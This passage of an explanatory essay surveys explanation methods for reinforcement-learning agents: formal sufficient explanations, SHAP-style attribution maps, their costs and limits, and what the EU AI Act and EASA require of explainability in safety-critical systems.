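| TurtleBot | Smallest | Chained copies | 2,228 s | 6 | 27.1% |
| TurtleBot | Smallest | Contrastive examples | 267 s | 5 | 96.8% |

The experiments covered 931 GridWorld runs and 647 TurtleBot runs, with a time limit of three hours per step. The averages leave out runs that hit the limit. This makes the chained copies look better than they are, since they solved fewer than a third of the runs when the task was to find the smallest explanation.

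In one GridWorld run of eight steps, fixing five of the 64 readings was enough to guarantee all eight actions. Four of the five appear to be the coordinates in the first step, and the other is one sensor reading in the sixth. The researchers present this as a meaningful insight, and it is the kind of claim about untested states that the first premise requires. But it should also worry a safety engineer, because if the explanation fixes no obstacle reading in the first step, the agent would follow the same path whatever its obstacle sensors reported at the start, within the transitions the researchers allowed. A sufficient explanation proves that the agent will repeat its action, but the repeated action could still be unsafe.

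The guarantee also depends on the description of which states can follow which. The TurtleBot analysis covered only runs in which every step, except perhaps the last, is a turn. When the robot turns on the spot by 30 degrees, each lidar reading moves to the neighbouring sensor and the distance to the target stays the same. Driving forward changes the readings in ways that depend on the shape of the room, so a proof that covered forward motion would need a more complicated model of the surroundings.

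### Larger networks and smaller changes

Later work has made sufficient explanations faster to compute, but mainly for image classifiers. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) merges neurons that behave alike into a smaller network and keeps track of the largest error this could cause. Any explanation sufficient for the smaller network is then provably sufficient for the original. If the verifier can't determine whether a pixel can be left out of the explanation, the method splits some of the merged neurons and retries.

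This reduced the average time for a photograph of a traffic sign from six and a half hours to just under three, and for a handwritten digit from 208 seconds to 122. Bassan and colleagues also tested Anchors and SIS, two heuristic methods that search for sufficient features by sampling. The explanations these methods produced were provably sufficient for at most 25% of the images, although Anchors took about a second or less. This comparison is fairer than the one with the navigation agents, because SHAP isn't designed to find sufficient features.

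*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) releases many pixels at once. Checking each pixel separately is not enough, because some may be safe to release alone but not together, like the red light and the brake lights. The method calculates a limit on the group's combined effect and releases the group only if an effect that large could not change the classification. For one traffic-sign network, its explanations averaged 322 pixels and took 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 pixels and 185 seconds for the earlier method VeriX+. Confirming that no further pixel could be released raised FAME's time to 138 seconds.

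These speeds come with a weaker guarantee. In the GridWorld experiments, the released readings could take any value the grid's rules allowed. In the traffic-sign experiments, each released pixel could change by at most 0.01, which is 1% of the range if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The proof therefore covers slight noise in the image but not an object that appears or disappears, so it would not show whether a camera-based driving agent would still drive on if a child stepped into the road. An explanation of 322 pixels may also be hard for a person to use.

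Sufficient explanations satisfy the second premise better than heuristic maps or Shapley values, but so far only for small agents or small changes to images. They also rely on verifiers that can check a safety property directly, so an engineer who can state the property may not need the explanation.

### Scores for traffic signals and power grids

Researchers have applied attribution to agents for real control problems, mostly with numerical inputs instead of images. Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019) trained an agent to control traffic signals and used SHAP to estimate how road detector readings affected its choice of signal phase. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2020) applied SHAP to an agent for emergency control of a power grid. In both cases the scores helped people interpret a trained agent, a less demanding use than deciding whether it may run a live system.

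Beechey and colleagues list both studies among earlier applications of Shapley values, and object that such work often leaves unclear whether the scores explain the agent's behaviour, its outcomes or its predictions. In an emergency, if a voltage reading scores highly because it lowers the expected return, the operator can infer that the grid is in trouble, but not that the low voltage made the agent disconnect a particular district.

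Some safety work on medical robots has relied on verification instead. Corsi and colleagues (2023) combined constraints during training with formal verification for colonoscopy navigation, and Pore and colleagues (2021) used verification for an agent that moves tissue during robotic surgery.

Uses like these show where the fourth step goes too far. It follows from the premises only if "safety evidence" means evidence that the agent is safe, but a map can also give engineers a reason to suspect that it is unsafe. If a map of a driving agent is dark over every pedestrian, they can put pedestrians in front of the car in a simulator to see whether it brakes. The test may prevent an accident, at the risk of wasting some time on a false alarm. A reassuring map doesn't justify skipping the test. Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate attribution maps, so a reassuring map deserves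 even less trust when it comes from someone who stands to gain from the agent's approval.

### What European rules ask for

The claim that regulatory bars are high can be checked against the European Union's AI Act, which places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, and Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and robustness. None of these articles prescribes an attribution method or requires a theorem about its scores. A heuristic map could therefore form part of the documentation, but a map that misleads the system's users would work against the purpose of Article 13.

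These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The first group includes AI in critical infrastructure, and the second includes medical devices. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms that the Act applies only in part and will take full effect in 2028. Under the 2024 text, motor vehicles and unmanned aircraft fall mainly under their own sectors' laws, and legislators must take the Act's requirements into account when they revise those laws.

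In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper on machine learning in aviation that treats explainability as a separate topic. The agency asks for information that is understandable, reliable and relevant, with detail and timing suited to the person who receives it. It distinguishes what pilots and other users need during operation from what developers, certifiers and accident investigators need before or afterwards. The paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning to later guidance.

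Unvalidated maps may not meet the demand for reliability, and proofs can take too long to meet the demand for good timing. In the TurtleBot experiments, the smallest sufficient explanations took an average of 267 seconds. An explanation that slow could help an investigator after an accident, but it would come too late for a pilot who has seconds to decide whether to overrule the agent.
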